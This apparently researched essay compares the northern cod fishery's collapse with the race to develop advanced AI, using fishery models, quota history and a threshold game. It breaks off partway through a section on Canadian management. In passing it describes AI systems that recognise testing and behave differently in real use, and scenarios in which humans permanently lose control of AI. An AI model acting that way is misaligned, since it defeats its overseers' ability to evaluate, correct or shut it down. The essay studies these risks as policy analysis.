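# Fishery Collapse at an Unknown Threshold as a Comparison for AI Racing

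## How a fish stock collapses, and why AI racing has been compared to it

A fishery collapses when its fish stock shrinks so far and so fast that people can no longer make a living from fishing it, and the stock then stays small for years. The best-known case is the northern cod stock off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, which once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. By the time Canada closed the fishery in 1992, Canadian and foreign fleets had fished the stock past its collapse point, which nobody had located in advance. The collapse point is the stock size or catch level beyond which a stock falls rapidly and does not soon recover.

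Some writers think the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could go the same way. Companies and governments develop AI as fast as they can because a rival would gain if they held back. These writers fear that the race will reach a point at which people lose control of the systems they have built, and as with the cod, nobody knows where that point is. Whether the comparison is useful depends partly on how fish stocks fail, and simple arithmetic is enough to explain the basic mechanism.

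### Surplus growth and the fixed catch

Food and space keep an unfished stock near its carrying capacity, the size at which new growth only makes up for the fish that die. When fishing thins the stock, the remaining fish have more to eat and more of their young survive, so the stock produces more weight in a year than it needs to stay the same size. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest report on the cod, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), calls this excess surplus production. If a fleet catches exactly the surplus, the stock stays the same size.

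The biologist Milner Schaefer put the idea into its standard form in 1954, with a formula known as the logistic model:

growth = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the weight of the stock, K is the carrying capacity, and r is the yearly rate at which a very small stock would grow if nothing held it back. Growth is zero when N is zero, because there are no fish to breed, and zero again when N reaches K. It peaks halfway between, so the sustainable harvest is largest when the stock is at half of carrying capacity. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which applies the fishery model to groups of AI agents, repeats this rule. Setting N to K/2 in the formula gives the maximum sustainable yield, rK/4.

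A stock with a growth rate of r = 0.4 and a carrying capacity of K = 1,000 thousand tonnes adds 0.4 × 500 × 0.5 = 100 thousand tonnes a year when it stands at 500 thousand tonnes. That is the most that fleets can take every year indefinitely. Managers who fix the annual catch at 110 thousand tonnes overshoot this limit by a tenth.

| Stock at start of year (thousand tonnes) | Growth | Catch | Change in stock |
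|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 110 | −10 |
| 300 | 84 | 110 | −26 |
| 200 | 64 | 110 | −46 |
| 100 | 36 | 110 | −74 |

In the first year the stock loses 2 percent of its weight. No survey could detect that. The department's 2026 estimate for northern cod, for example, is 542 thousand tonnes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 423 to 696 thousand. In the example, the stock starts at 500 thousand tonnes and falls to 387 thousand after ten years and 293 thousand after fifteen. It drops below 200 thousand in the eighteenth year, and in the twenty-second there are too few fish left to fill the quota. Until then, anyone who watched only the landings would have seen the same 110 thousand tonnes every year.

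The final collapse is fast because the fleet takes a fixed tonnage each year. A smaller stock grows less, so the same catch shrinks it by more each year. A fleet that took a fixed share of the stock would avoid this. If it made the same error of a tenth, taking 22 percent each year instead of the ideal 20, the stock would settle at 450 thousand tonnes and yield 99 thousand tonnes a year, only slightly below the best possible yield.

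In real stocks, r and K change over time. The department links the cod's productivity to ocean climate and the supply of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, so a catch that was safe in one decade may be too high in the next.

### Three things called a threshold

People who discuss fisheries use "threshold" to mean a level of catch, a size of stock, or a limit set in official rules, and these work quite differently.

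The catch threshold in the example is 100 thousand tonnes a year. Any larger fixed catch will wipe out the stock, whatever its starting size. A smaller catch can also wipe it out if the stock is already low. At a fixed catch of 90 thousand tonnes a year, the model stock settles at about 658 thousand tonnes if it starts above 342 thousand, but if a run of bad years pushes it below 342 thousand, the same catch wipes it out. This danger point falls if the catch is reduced and disappears if fishing stops.

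Depensation produces a threshold of stock size that fishing limits cannot shift. In the logistic model small stocks are vigorous. Each tonne of fish adds 0.36 tonnes a year when the stock stands at 100, against 0.2 tonnes at 500, and with all boats in harbour the stock climbs from 100 back to 500 in six years. Some populations may do the opposite when they get small. Scattered fish may fail to find partners, or predators may eat a larger share of the young, and growth per fish then falls as numbers fall. Biologists call this depensation. In its mild form it only slows recovery. In its severe form growth turns negative below some critical size A, which modellers can represent by adding a term to the formula:

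growth = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

If A is 100 thousand tonnes, a stock of 80 thousand tonnes shrinks by about 6 thousand tonnes in a year without fishing. Of the three thresholds, only severe depensation would make a collapse permanent even under a complete fishing ban.

The limit reference point is the official stock size below which managers judge that serious harm is occurring. It is measured in spawning stock biomass, the estimated total weight of the fish old enough to breed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada sets it for the northern cod at 40 percent of the biomass that would give the maximum sustainable yield, and sets an upper line at 80 percent. A stock is in the "Critical Zone" below the lower line, the "Cautious Zone" between the two, and the "Healthy Zone" above the upper line. If every fish in the worked example could breed, the lines would be at 200 and 400 thousand tonnes. Crossing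 either line does not itself change anything for the fish. Both lines are based on estimates and change when those estimates are revised, as happened for the cod between 2023 and 2026.

### Open access

The economist H. Scott Gordon gave the classic explanation, also in 1954, of why people who depend on a stock would overfish it. Under open access, where nobody can keep others out, boats go on joining the fishery for as long as a trip is profitable. Suppose that in the example a boat covers its costs whenever the stock is above 300 thousand tonnes. New boats then arrive until the stock falls to 300 thousand tonnes, where the whole fleet lands 84 thousand tonnes a year and makes no profit. A single owner would have stopped far earlier and earned more from less fishing, but a skipper who holds back under open access leaves the fish for someone else, so skippers race to catch them first. In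 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons. He described herders on a shared pasture, each of whom keeps the whole gain from one more animal and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. In Gordon's version, boats that lose money stop fishing before they catch the last fish. Ruin is also not inevitable, because communities can maintain a shared resource by monitoring its users and punishing overuse in graded steps, as *Draining the Energy Commons* recounts from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues.

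### The northern cod from 1954 to 2026

The outline of the case, mostly from the department's assessment, is short:

- 1954 to 1968: estimates of the stock begin in 1954, and the yearly catch peaks at 810 thousand tonnes in 1968.
- 1970s and 1980s: the stock declines through the late 1970s, with foreign fleets taking much of the catch until 1977, and recovers for a time in the 1980s.
- 1992 to 1995: Canada declares a moratorium in 1992, and spawning stock biomass reaches its lowest estimated level in 1995.
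- 2024: Canada lifts the moratorium and authorises removals of 21,317 tonnes for the first season.
- 2026: the department estimates spawning stock biomass at 542 thousand tonnes and places the stock in the Healthy Zone.

### Loss of control as the point of collapse

In the comparison with AI, the collapsed fish stock corresponds to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down advanced AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes similar wording from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

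Safety work takes time, and a rival in the AI race may not wait for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build AI more capable than people. A country may be overtaken by its rival, the contest may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races, but the third is new and would harm the winner as well as the loser. The leading companies have themselves asked for a way to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means holding AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the heads of rival companies soon voiced their support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed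 a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Nobody can say where the threshold is, partly because the danger is hard to measure. Developers judge a new model by testing it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently in real use. It adds that failure to find a danger in such tests does not show that the danger is small. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the report also found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they would.

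More research may not settle some basic disputes about the future and safety of AI in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects these disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving represents them with a chance of about 50 percent that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, but does not claim the figure is precise. Readers can reject that figure and still accept that the disputes may not be settled in time. People disagree about how bad it would be to cross the dangerous threshold, as well as where it lies.

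Someone could cross a threshold of this kind without knowing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mathematically models two competing firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. The firms face no risk of disaster while their capabilities stay below the threshold. Above it, they face some chance of disaster per unit of time, which does not fall as the leader moves further past the threshold. A firm in that position could go for some time without a disaster and conclude that the threshold must be higher.

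Loss of control over AI may also have no single point at which it happens. The early literature treated it as a threshold event, in which a capable system either remains under human control or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes later work in which people lose control gradually, as they come to depend on AI systems and stop taking part in decisions they used to make. A gradual loss would make the cliff edge a less fitting image, but it would not weaken the comparison with fisheries. At a fixed catch of 110, the model stock declines slowly and then quickly, following the same rule throughout, with no particular size at which its behaviour changes.

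Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the 2026 safety report's wording, "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between those two cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use, found no consensus, and noted that the European code does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. They propose three grades. "Deviation" is harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can still contain with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is a permanent outcome such as human extinction.

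The fear that a loss of control would be permanent applies to the strict sense of the term, in which people can no longer control AI systems more capable than themselves. After a fish stock collapses, a fisheries minister can still order boats to stop fishing and wait to see whether the fish recover, but people who had lost control of such AI systems would have no way to make them stop.

### Who has made the comparison

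Writers on AI races compare them to the Cold War more often than to fisheries, which they mostly mention in passing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for instance, likens the AI race to the nuclear arms race, in which each side pursued its short-term interest and the result was worse for everyone.

The best-known passage is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It lists outcomes that nobody wants but many people help to cause, such as recessions and climate change, and ends with overfishing. Every fisher does best by catching as much as possible, because "the actions of a single person won't make much of a difference". The next paragraph calls an AI arms race "an example of a collective action problem". Hendrycks gives the example of a war in which commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous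 weapons if they use them, and a 100 percent chance of defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. If we ignore the chance of losing the war anyway, such a commander should use the weapons unless losing control of them would be more than ten times as bad as defeat, and people at war often see defeat as the end of everything.

Hendrycks gives the two cases as examples of one type and does not work out an analogy between them. The fisher in the passage may know that the stock will soon collapse, just as the commanders know their odds. So the passage is about people who continue towards a danger they can see, which is a different problem from a threshold nobody can locate. This arguably makes the case for racing harder to answer, since better information would not stop these people.

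*AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its argument on the example of a fishing pond. The author argues that everyone has an incentive to build more powerful AI because there is money in it, and that each advance makes an unstoppable system more likely. The author concedes that one person's overfishing eventually leaves less for the others, whereas one firm's better AI probably makes other people richer "up until a critical point". A reader replied that with a little stretching every coordination problem becomes a tragedy of the commons, and that it was a real stretch to treat a world free of dangerous AI as a resource that people consume. The reader added that the comparison does not help with solutions, because the usual remedy is to assign property rights to somebody who can exclude other users. Asked why it was a stretch, a commenter answered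 that the resource is hard to quantify, and that nobody can define how use reduces it or what replenishes it.

The reply has merit because every quantity in the worked example above depends on N, K and r, and none of the three has a counterpart in the post.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay James Miller posted on LessWrong in January 2026, pairs thirteen ways superintelligent AI could go wrong with historical cases. Miller reports writing it with extensive help from AI. Miller cites North Atlantic cod as a stock that competition drove to commercial collapse, and writes that the race to build powerful AI "has the same shape" and that "everyone can see the danger" there too. That description is questionable for the northern cod, because nobody knew at what point the stock would collapse.

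Little has been written that directly compares fishery collapse with AI racing. Hendrycks and Miller each give the fishery a paragraph or less, the forum post is not much longer, and none of the three covers how a stock grows or fails. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, fits commons problems and AI governance into one game-theoretic scheme, which is general enough to include bank runs and space debris. The most careful treatment of fishing beside AI may be *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that rejects the parallel. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. Most of the evidence on whether the comparison holds therefore has to come from separate work on fisheries, shared resources and AI races.

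### Four views of the comparison

People who compare fishery collapse with AI racing can draw four different conclusions. The first is that rivals will race past a collapse point they cannot locate, because each gains by pressing on and none can show the others where to stop. The second, drawn from the cod fishery, is that racing was not the main cause of the collapse, because by the 1980s a single government controlled most of the fishery, misjudged the stock, and set the catch too high. The third, more hopeful conclusion is that rivals can stop in time when the conditions are right, as the users of some fisheries and other shared resources have done. The fourth is that the lessons of fishing do not apply, because AI development is a contest for a prize and has no shared stock to deplete.

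## The view that rivals will race past a collapse point they cannot locate

The case for this view draws on history and game theory. Between the mid-1950s and 1977, a dozen or more countries fished the northern cod, and their yearly catch climbed to a record and then fell by more than half in five years. With climate negotiations in mind, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg devised a game that explains why rivals may carry on past a danger they cannot locate, even if they would stop short of one they could.

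### Factory trawlers on the cod grounds

Until the 1950s the cod had an unplanned refuge from fishing. Inshore fishers from Newfoundland and Labrador caught them with hooks and traps, mainly in summer, when the fish came into shallow water to feed. At other times the cod gathered to spawn in deep water at the outer edge of the offshore banks, where this gear could not reach them. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a study for Canada's fisheries minister, puts the average annual catch before 1959 at no more than 250,000 tonnes, and the best years at under 350,000.

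Trawlers opened up the refuge by dragging large bag-shaped nets through deep water, so their crews did not have to wait for the fish to come to them. Older trawlers kept their catch in crushed ice, which preserved it for two weeks at most. Factory trawlers removed that limit by processing and freezing the fish on board. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Fisheries Technology Since Confederation*, the first factory trawler to reach the Grand Banks, the fishing grounds off Newfoundland, was the British ship Fairtry in 1954. It was more than 280 feet long and carried filleting machines, quick-freezing equipment, cold stores and a fishmeal plant. Hundreds more followed from around the world.

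France, Spain and Portugal had fished these waters for centuries. After the Second World War, new fleets arrived from the Soviet Union, Poland, Germany, Japan and Cuba, as the Canadian Museum of History's *The Twentieth Century Explosion* recounts. The Soviet Union had lost more than 5,000 fishing vessels in the war, but by 1967 it was the world's third-largest fishing nation, according to Sealy, in *Soviet Fisheries*. Poor fishing nearer home was one reason for building ships that could work so far away. *The Development of Systems for Exploiting Distant-water Fisheries* mentions falling catch rates in the Barents Sea in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

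Canada had little legal power to keep these ships out. International practice gave a coastal state control of the first three miles of sea. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Problems in the Fishery, 1950* dates Canada's 12-mile limit to 1969 and its 200-mile limit to 1977. The number of trawlers fishing in the northwest Atlantic rose from 540 in 1953 to 975 in 1962.

The cod catch peaked in 1968 at about 810,000 tonnes. ICNAF's *Nominal catches (1965-74) by country and stock area* (1976), a set of tables from the international commission that regulated the fishery, gives a total of 807,000 and shows who took it:

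| Country | Catch of northern cod in 1968 (thousand tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 152 | 19% |
| Spain | 151 | 19% |
| Canada | 123 | 15% |
| Soviet Union | 118 | 15% |
| France | 82 | 10% |
| All others | 181 | 22% |

By 1973 the total catch had fallen to 355,000 tonnes. The inshore fishers, who had caught up to 200,000 tonnes a year in the 1950s, landed only 35,000 in 1974, according to the Department of Fisheries and Oceans' *Toward a Policy for the Utilization of Northern Cod* (1979). The total catch kept falling until 1978, when it reached about 140,000 tonnes, but by then strict quotas were limiting it. The 1973 and 1974 figures are better evidence that the fish had become scarce, because in those years the fleets were allowed to catch far more than they did.

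### Late and generous quotas

The fishing countries did have a common regulator, the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries (ICNAF), which first met in 1951 under a treaty that aimed to make possible "a maximum sustained catch". Kulka's *History and Description of the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries* explains that each member had one vote, decisions needed a two-thirds majority, and a measure took effect only four months after member governments gave notice that they accepted it. Membership grew from five countries in 1951 to eighteen in 1975. Governments could also object, as Iceland did over cod quotas for 1974, which extended the objection period by 60 days (ICNAF 1974).

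Warning signs appeared before the catch peaked. *Fishery Regulations in the ICNAF Area* reports that the yearly catch of all species in the commission's area rose from 1.7 million tonnes when the treaty took effect to 3.9 million in 1968. By 1967, however, boats were catching less for each unit of fishing effort. *Development of National Quotas by the International Commission for the Northwest Atlantic* adds that by then the existing rules on net mesh size clearly could not maintain the stocks. Proposals for national quotas followed as early as 1968.

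The commission proposed its first quotas in June 1969, for haddock, and its first national shares in February 1972, for herring. It proposed the first quota for northern cod in June 1972, for 1973. Fleets therefore fished northern cod with no limit on the total catch through the record year of 1968 and for four years after it.

The catch limit restricted fishing very little when it was introduced. ICNAF lists a quota of 665,500 tonnes for 1973, including 90,000 tonnes that it expected Canada to take in waters outside ICNAF's authority. The fleets caught 354,509 tonnes, little more than half of the quota. In 1974 they caught 372,647 tonnes of a permitted 656,700. The Soviet fleet filled its national share in both years, but in 1973 Portugal caught only 63 percent of its share and Spain 47 percent. The commission cut the quota to 554,000 tonnes for 1975 and 300,000 for 1976. By then, the Department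 of Fisheries and Oceans later wrote, it had become obvious that the earlier limits were too high. The scientists' figure for 1977 was 160,000 tonnes.

Such generous quotas may have come from bargaining, ignorance or both, and the record does not show how much each mattered for northern cod. Members could easily agree on a quota high enough for all of them to go on fishing as before, and according to a paper in ICNAF's records, people knew at the time that the 1973 quotas for haddock and herring exceeded the scientists' advice. As for ignorance, Pinhorn and Wells (1974), in *Calculation of total allowable catches (TAC's) for 1975 for the cod stocks*, had no sampling data for 1972 and only scanty data for 1973 on the neighbouring cod stock to the north.

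The limit is hard to locate even in hindsight. Harris judges that the northern cod could sustain a catch of 300,000 tonnes a year in the first half of the twentieth century, but not 600,000 in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The limit could have been anywhere in that 300,000-tonne range. Harris adds that even a perfect estimate would have held only as long as nothing else in the ocean changed.

### What a country would have lost by holding back

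If Portugal, which had the largest catch in 1968, had kept its whole fleet at home that year, the other countries would still have taken 655,000 tonnes, above the level Harris considers unsustainable. No other country could have brought the catch below that level by stopping alone, since each took less than Portugal. If Portugal, Spain and Canada had all stopped, the rest would have taken about 381,000 tonnes. To bring the catch down to 300,000 tonnes, the four largest fishing nations would all have had to stop, or every country would have had to cut its catch by 63 percent.

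These calculations hold only if nobody else would have caught the fish that Portugal left. Spanish or Soviet boats would probably have caught some of them, so Portugal would have achieved even less by holding back alone.

Under open access, every fleet could have caught any cod that survived and their offspring. Portugal took 19 percent of the catch, so each tonne it gave up would have had to grow to more than five tonnes before its own fleet recovered the loss. In the earlier worked example, even a very small stock grew by no more than 40 percent a year.

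Some countries also had more to lose from a collapse than others. The Department of Fisheries and Oceans observes that the foreign fleets could go elsewhere when the fish ran short, but the inshore fishers could not. These fishers therefore had the most reason to protect the stock, but they were too small a part of the fishery to save it by fishing less.

This is good evidence that rivals can take far too much from a shared stock even when a regulator is in place, but weaker evidence that uncertainty about the limit was to blame. On these figures, Portugal appears to have an incentive to overfish whether or not anybody knows the limit, and a commission with exact figures might still have voted for generous quotas. We need theory to separate the effect of not knowing the limit from the ordinary temptation to let others make the sacrifice.

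### The threshold game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, designed a game with a collapse point that players cannot locate. They say it fits fishery quotas, among other situations, because many species have an unknown critical minimum population and nobody can count the fish directly.

Ten players each start with 11 euros and can give up to twenty units to a common project. Each player's first ten units cost 0.10 euros each, and the other ten cost 1 euro each. Every unit given returns 0.05 euros to each of the ten players, including the giver. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, every player loses 15 euros, however much they gave.

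Without the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. A cheap unit costs its giver 0.10 euros and returns 0.05 to the giver, so a selfish player gives none. But it returns 0.50 to the group as a whole, so if all ten players gave all their cheap units, each would finish with 15 euros instead of 11. An expensive unit costs 1 euro and returns only 0.50 to the group, so giving it leaves the group worse off.

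Now suppose there is a threshold, and everyone knows that it is 150 units. An equal split is 15 units each, meaning all ten cheap units and five dear ones. Each player spends 6 euros, gets back 7.50 from the group's 150 units, and finishes with 12.50. If nobody gives anything, each player loses 15 of the 11 euros and finishes at minus 4. (The players also received a separate 20 euros, so that nobody really ended up in debt.)

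A player who expects the others to give 15 units each does best by giving 15 too, because the group misses the threshold if any unit is withheld. Withholding one expensive unit saves 1 euro but triggers the loss of 15 euros. Withholding all fifteen saves 6 euros, but the player then finishes with 2.75 euros instead of 12.50.

The players could still fall short of 150. If each expects the others to give nothing, giving nothing is again the best reply, because one player has only 20 units. The players therefore need to agree on which outcome to aim for. That is much easier than solving a prisoner's dilemma, since a selfish player would want to keep a promise to give 15.

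In the other version of the game, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. A total of 100 is sure to fail, 200 is sure to succeed, and each unit in between raises the chance of success by one percentage point. An extra unit is therefore worth 0.20 euros to the player who gives it, which is one percent of 15 euros (0.15) plus the usual return of 0.05. An expensive unit costs 1 euro, so no selfish player gives one. The same unit is worth ten times as much to the group, or 2 euros, twice its cost.

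Cooperation then breaks down in steps. Suppose all ten players begin by contributing everything, for a total of 200 units and no risk of disaster. Each finishes with 10 euros. If one player instead keeps ten expensive units, the total drops to 190 and the chance of disaster rises to 10 percent, but that player's expected payoff rises from 10 euros to 18. The other nine have the same incentive. If they all act on it, the total drops to 100, disaster is certain, and everyone finishes with nothing. Contributing the cheap units then no longer reduces the risk. Each costs a player 0.10 euros and returns only 0.05, so a selfish player keeps those too, and everyone finishes with minus 4 euros.

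Both versions have an average threshold of 150 and a loss of 15, and differ only in what the players know about the threshold. Real people are less selfish than the theory assumes, and in the laboratory they gave something in the uncertain version, though usually far too little.

The game also separates uncertainty about the threshold from uncertainty about the size of the loss. If the threshold is known to be 150 but the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros, withholding an expensive unit that is needed to reach the threshold still saves 1 euro and costs at least 10. A player who expects the others to contribute their share has reason to cooperate whenever the loss is more than 5.25 euros, the gain from withholding all fifteen units. People can therefore disagree a good deal about the size of a disaster and still agree to avoid it, if they know where it begins.

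*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compares a game with an uncertain threshold to one with no threshold. In theory, selfish players give nothing in either game, even though they have much more to lose when a threshold exists. Failing to cooperate costs each player 4 euros without a threshold (the difference between 15 and 11) and 14 euros with an uncertain one (the difference between 10 and minus 4).

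### How well the players must know the threshold

Between a known threshold and a range of 100 units there must be a point at which cooperation fails, and a little algebra finds it. Let R be the width of the range. Each unit inside the range raises the chance of success by 1/R, so it is worth 15/R + 0.05 to its giver. The giver will part with a dear unit only if this is at least 1:

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1, so R ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8

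Cooperation therefore needs a range of possible thresholds narrower than about 16 units. If the middle of the range is 150, the players must know that the threshold is between about 142 and 158, or within roughly 5 percent of the middle.

| Width of the range (units) | Added chance of success per unit | Worth to the giver (euros) | Worth to the group (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.55 | 15.50 |
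| 15.8 | 6.3% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.35 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The change is sudden. Research that narrows the range from 100 units to 50 does not help selfish players cooperate, because an expensive unit is still worth only 0.35 to its giver. Narrowing it further to 15 makes full cooperation possible. So better science may appear useless for a long time before it helps, and in some cases it may never become good enough.

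A selfish player cooperates when R, the range in which the threshold may lie, is less than X/(c − b), where X is the loss, c is the cost of an expensive unit and b is that unit's ordinary return. A larger loss therefore makes cooperation easier. For the group to cooperate over a range of 100 units, the loss would have to be at least 95 euros for each player instead of 15.

### The game in AI terms

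In a race to build advanced AI, the players are the companies or countries developing it. A unit of restraint is anything a developer gives up that makes loss of control less likely. Easy units might include testing a model before release and guarding it against theft, which a careful company has some reason to do anyway. Harder units slow the developer down, for example by delaying the training of a more capable model for a month while rivals carry on. The small return to everyone stands for benefits that do not depend on the threshold, such as fewer ordinary accidents.

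The threshold is the total restraint that developers must exercise between them to keep control of their systems. This is consistent with the usual view of the danger point as a level of capability, because the lower that level is, the more restraint developers need to stay below it. If their combined restraint falls short, they lose control, which harms careful and reckless developers alike.

Suppose there are ten developers, and safety depends on the total number of months they delay. If everybody knew that safety required 150 months in total, each developer would know that ending its delay early meant disaster for itself as well. If the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200 months, one more month's delay by one developer would raise the chance of safety by one percentage point. That developer would bear the whole loss of customers, investors and reputation, while its rivals would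 get the same extra safety for nothing.

A developer's willingness to accept that bargain depends on how bad it thinks the disaster would be. With the game's small return, the formula puts the dividing line at a delay of 95 months. A developer that minds loss of control more than a delay of about eight years should therefore hold back, even if it is entirely selfish and has no agreement with anyone. This is a serious difficulty for the view that rivals will race, because anyone who expects to die in the disaster would presumably accept eight years' delay to avoid it.

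The view can still hold despite this difficulty if developers doubt enough that the danger exists. A developer that sees only a 10 percent chance that there is any threshold would hold back only if it considered the disaster ten times as bad, equivalent to more than 79 years of delay. The same is true if the range is ten times wider. A much wider range is plausible, because few people would claim to know the necessary delay to within 100 developer-months.

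A developer that delays by a month may also lose far more than a month's income. If a short lead decides who wins, the developer may think that holding back would let a rival it fears win. The commanders in Hendrycks's example used autonomous weapons because they saw defeat as almost as bad as losing control. The game therefore gives more reason to expect racing between hostile governments than between companies that mainly want to make money, unless those companies have also persuaded themselves that a rival's victory would be catastrophic.

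In the game, every tonne of cod left in the sea helps the stock, whoever leaves it there. Restraint by AI developers may not accumulate in this way, because loss of control may depend on the most capable system, as it does in the model of two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The leader then faces much the same decision as a player in the game, since each step forward adds to the risk. A developer behind the leader does not reduce the risk by slowing down unless the leader slows down too.

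The formula for when a selfish player cooperates does not include the number of players, so two rivals need to know the threshold just as precisely as ten do. The number of players does affect how much they lose by failing to cooperate. With two players and the same payoffs, a dear unit in a range of 100 units is worth only 0.40 to the pair, which is less than it costs, so they are better off not giving it. In an AI race, most of those who would suffer from a disaster are not developers and have no units to give, so two companies could agree perfectly with each other and still take risks that the rest of the world would refuse.

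### Repeated choices and an unknown range

One objection is that the game is too simple to support many conclusions about real races. The players choose only once, at the same time. They also know that the threshold is between 100 and 200, whereas nobody can give AI developers such a range. Real rivals make many decisions over many years. They can watch and respond to each other, and perhaps learn something about the danger as they approach it.

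Repeating the game does change the calculation. In the uncertain game, an expensive unit costs its giver 1 euro and returns 0.20, so it covers its cost if it leads the other players to give at least four more than they otherwise would. If all nine match it, the giver receives 2 euros. A player who can offer to give a unit if the others do, and can check that they have, has a selfish reason to cooperate even though nobody knows the threshold. This is the objection's best point, and it means the game cannot show that a race is inevitable.

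The cod fishery suggests that meeting regularly may not be enough to make rivals restrain themselves. The members of ICNAF met every year from 1951 to compile their catches, discuss the scientific evidence and vote on rules. They still took more than twenty years to agree on a quota for northern cod, and the first one was nearly twice what the fleets could catch. Members had many chances to match each other's restraint, but few ways to penalize anyone who didn't show it.

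Learning along the way helps only if the warning comes before the damage. Some models of repeated choice find that an unknown threshold makes people more cautious, since each step might be the one that crosses it. The cod fleets had a warning of sorts in the falling catch rates of the 1960s, but their record catch came a year after those rates had exposed the weakness of the existing rules. AI developers may get clearer signs, such as a minor loss of control that they manage to reverse. They may also get none if, by luck, nothing goes wrong for a while after they pass the danger point.

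The objection about the range mostly supports the view. The players at least know that the threshold is between 100 and 200. With less information, they would have to spread their guesses more widely, and each unit would reduce the risk of collapse by less. It would not help much if some values were more likely than others. Suppose the probability rises steadily from zero at 100 units to a peak at 150 and falls back to zero at 200. A unit at the peak would be worth 0.35 to its giver, well below the 1 that an expensive unit costs. An expensive unit would be worth giving only if the players thought there was more than a 6 percent chance that the threshold lay at that exact unit.

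Without a known range, rivals can also disagree about where the danger lies. In the game, a player who is sure that the group has already given enough, or that the threshold is out of reach, doesn't expect contributing another unit to make anyone safer. Similarly, an AI developer who thinks loss of control is a fantasy and one who thinks it is now unavoidable would both keep building.

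## The view that one government misread the stock, and racing was secondary

Canada extended its fishing limit to 200 miles in 1977, and from then on a single government set the quotas for most of the northern cod. Fifteen years later it closed the fishery because so few fish were left. On this view, the race between a dozen or more countries explains why the stock was small in 1977, but not the final collapse, which came after most of the other countries had left. Canada's scientists had greatly overestimated the number of cod, and its ministers were slow to cut quotas once the scientists found their mistake.

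### What foreign fleets still took

The new limit left out part of the stock. The Grand Bank extends beyond it at the Nose, where northern cod swim in and out of Canadian waters. Foreign boats there caught much more than their official allocations. The table compares the foreign catches that Harris lists with the Canadian quotas given in *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a master's report from Memorial University of Newfoundland.

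| Year | Canadian quota (thousand tonnes) | Foreign allocation | Reported foreign catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 250 | 16 | 44 |
| 1986 | 250 | 10 | 67 |
| 1987 | 247 | 10 | 36 |

The foreign figures cover both sides of the limit, so the catch outside it may have been a little lower. In 1986 Spain and Portugal took more than four fifths of the foreign catch in the northern cod's area and the waters next to it. Portugal reported 37,353 tonnes, 28 times its allocation. Actual catches may have been higher, since people Harris considered reliable said that even ships carrying Canadian observers often underreported by up to 25 percent.

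If Canadian boats caught their full quota in 1986, foreign boats took about a fifth of the northern cod landed that year. The share was probably similar in 1991, when foreign fleets reported catching more than 50,000 tonnes (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000, *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*). There was still a race at the edge of the zone, but Canada alone decided the size of the other four fifths of the catch.

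### A recovery that hid the overfishing

After 1977, Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans aimed to let boats take about 20 percent of the harvestable stock each year. *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science* puts that stock at 526,000 tonnes in 1977 and roughly twice that by 1985. The department expected the stock to soon support catches of up to 400,000 tonnes a year. The Canadian quota rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1988.

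The stock grew until about 1984, but Harris attributes most of the growth to luck. Unusually large numbers of young cod had survived to join the fishery, and they made up for boats taking at least twice the intended share. The scientists saw the stock growing, as they had predicted, and concluded that their policy was working.

Inshore fishers had reason to doubt the government's assessment of the stock. Their catch fell from about 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, according to Harris's figures added up across gear types. Offshore trawler crews were still finding plenty of fish, and government scientists blamed cold water for the poor inshore season of 1985.

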